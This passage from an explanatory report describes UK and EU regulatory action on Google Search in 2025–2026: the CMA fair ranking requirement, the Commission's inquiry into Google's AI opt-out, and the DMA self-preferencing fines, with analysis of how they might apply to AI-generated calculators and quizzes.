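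A second requirement, on fair ranking, followed on 17 June. Under the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), Google must rank organic (unpaid) results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside AI features. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* defines AI features as general search features that depend on generative AI, which is broad enough to include generated interfaces.

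A calculator site could use this rule if Google unfairly ranked its link below a competitor's. It's less clear whether the rule helps a site that objects to Google's own calculator, because a generated interface isn't an organic result in the usual sense.

Google had six months to comply with the fair ranking requirement, according to SCL's *CMA announces further action on Google search services in UK*, so the deadline is in mid-December 2026. Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* reports that the Professional Publishers Association objected to a further six-month exemption for experiments with new search features. The association thinks the exemption gives Google too much room to make damaging changes before the requirement fully applies.

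### The EU's investigation into publishers' content

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a formal investigation into Google's use of content for AI on 9 December 2025. In the summer of 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's AI search opt-out (Reuters, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). Replies were due on 28 August (Stanciuc, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, 2026). Google finished releasing the opt-out three days later, so some publishers may have had to judge it without having used it.

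The investigation was still open at the end of October, and five French publishers' groups had just added a complaint. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that their evidence came from the French launch on 22 July. If the Commission finds against Google, it can fine the company up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue.

This investigation could cover a generated tool that relies on a website's figures. The owner of a loan calculator would first have to show that Google used something from the site beyond the formula, and Google may not have done so.

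Google responds to complaints about its use of website content by saying that its AI features link prominently to websites and that owners who object can opt out. Before it built the opt-out setting, it argued in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that new controls must avoid "breaking Search" and confusing people. The setting gives publishers a choice they didn't have before, but it doesn't include payment for those who stay in.

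The Commission is also examining a Google policy that can demote publishers' sites for hosting material from commercial partners. It opened the case in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on very large online platforms, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. The policy could affect a newspaper that hosts a lender's calculator, but the case is about ordinary ranking, not tools that Google makes.

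### The EU's decision on Google's own services

The DMA also bars Google from ranking its own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined it €460 million for doing so and €430 million over its rules for app developers. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) mentions shopping, hotels, transport and sports. The full decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), also covers translation and games, but not calculators or unit converters.

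Of the services in the Commission's decision, the games are the most similar to a generated tool. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* describes the box that appears when someone searches for "play solitaire", with a play button and a menu of Google's other games and tools. Because Google writes these games itself and doesn't get them from any website, the Commission found that they weren't part of the search engine, which the law defines as a service that searches, in principle, all websites.

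For searches like this, a feature counts as a separate service if it lets people do something on the results page that has nothing to do with searching the internet. The Commission then asks whether other companies' similar services appear in the results and whether Google favours its own. Nobody has formally applied this test to a generated calculator, but the comparison would look something like this:

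| Question | Google's solitaire game | A generated loan calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Is it separate from the search engine? | Yes, because Google codes it and people play it on the page | Arguably, because Google's model codes it and people calculate on the page |
| Do similar services appear in the results? | Yes | Yes |
| Does Google favour its own? | Yes | Probably, if it appears in an AI Overview above the links |

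Only the top row is open to much dispute, and Google's translation box is the most useful comparison for it. The Commission treats translating a phrase on the results page as something other than searching, and entering a loan to get a monthly payment seems very similar. Google's pH visual is a harder case because it mainly explains something the student wanted to know, so Google could reasonably call it an answer in picture form.

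Two other parts of the Commission's reasoning would help the owners of tool pages. Services count as similar if they perform similar tasks, even if users wouldn't switch between them. The Commission also doesn't have to prove that Google's conduct caused harm, which matters a lot for calculators because nobody has measured how many visits generated interfaces take from them.

Google's practice quizzes for exams like the SAT may be even more open to challenge than its calculators. The Commission decided that Google's sports results were a separate service partly because most of the data was licensed from a particular group of companies, and the quizzes similarly use content from four chosen partners. The Commission also held that Google treats companies unequally if, without good reason, they must become its business partners to get the same prominence. A test-prep site without a partnership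 could try to use both points against Google.

#### What stands in the way

The decision doesn't apply to AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them, but the Commission has given no timetable for the discussions.

A court in Frankfurt, Germany, took a narrow view of what counts as a separate product and dismissed a surgeon's claim over an AI Overview, according to PPC Land. It did not decide whether AI summaries are part of a search engine under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The court confirmed that Google can be liable for false information in an AI Overview, which could matter to someone who relied on a generated calculator with a wrong formula.

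Google's parent company, Alphabet, told the Commission that search results can take any form, including direct answers. It argued that a feature is a separate service only if evidence of users' behavior shows that they use it for a different purpose. The Commission accepted that results can take any form but judges a feature's purpose by what the feature does. Google could similarly argue that someone who types "loan calculator" wants an answer, and that a generated calculator provides it.

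In public, Google has mostly talked about the effect on users. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act* that the company was having to remove features Europeans love, such as instant hotel prices, because of "a small group of self-serving complainants". In July the company was considering an appeal, which wouldn't suspend its duty to comply.

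#### How Google might comply

Google can comply by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing its own service's advantage. It had 60 days to do so, until about 21 September. If it fails to comply, the Commission can charge it up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, or about €49 million a day on Alphabet's 2025 figures. Pyyny (2026) reported in *Google taipui* on 8 September that Google had made significant changes to Search across Europe.

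*Google's Snake, Pac-Man and Solitaire face axe in EU due to DMA* (Hirst, 2026) reported in April that Google was testing EU search results without these games or its quizzes. Four months later, Google announced that its new practice quizzes were available worldwide, but didn't explain how they fit with that test.

Equal prominence would help a calculator site more, since Google might have to show the site's tool as prominently as the generated one. If Google removed its calculator instead, results pages would again be free of that competitor, but only for searches in the EU.
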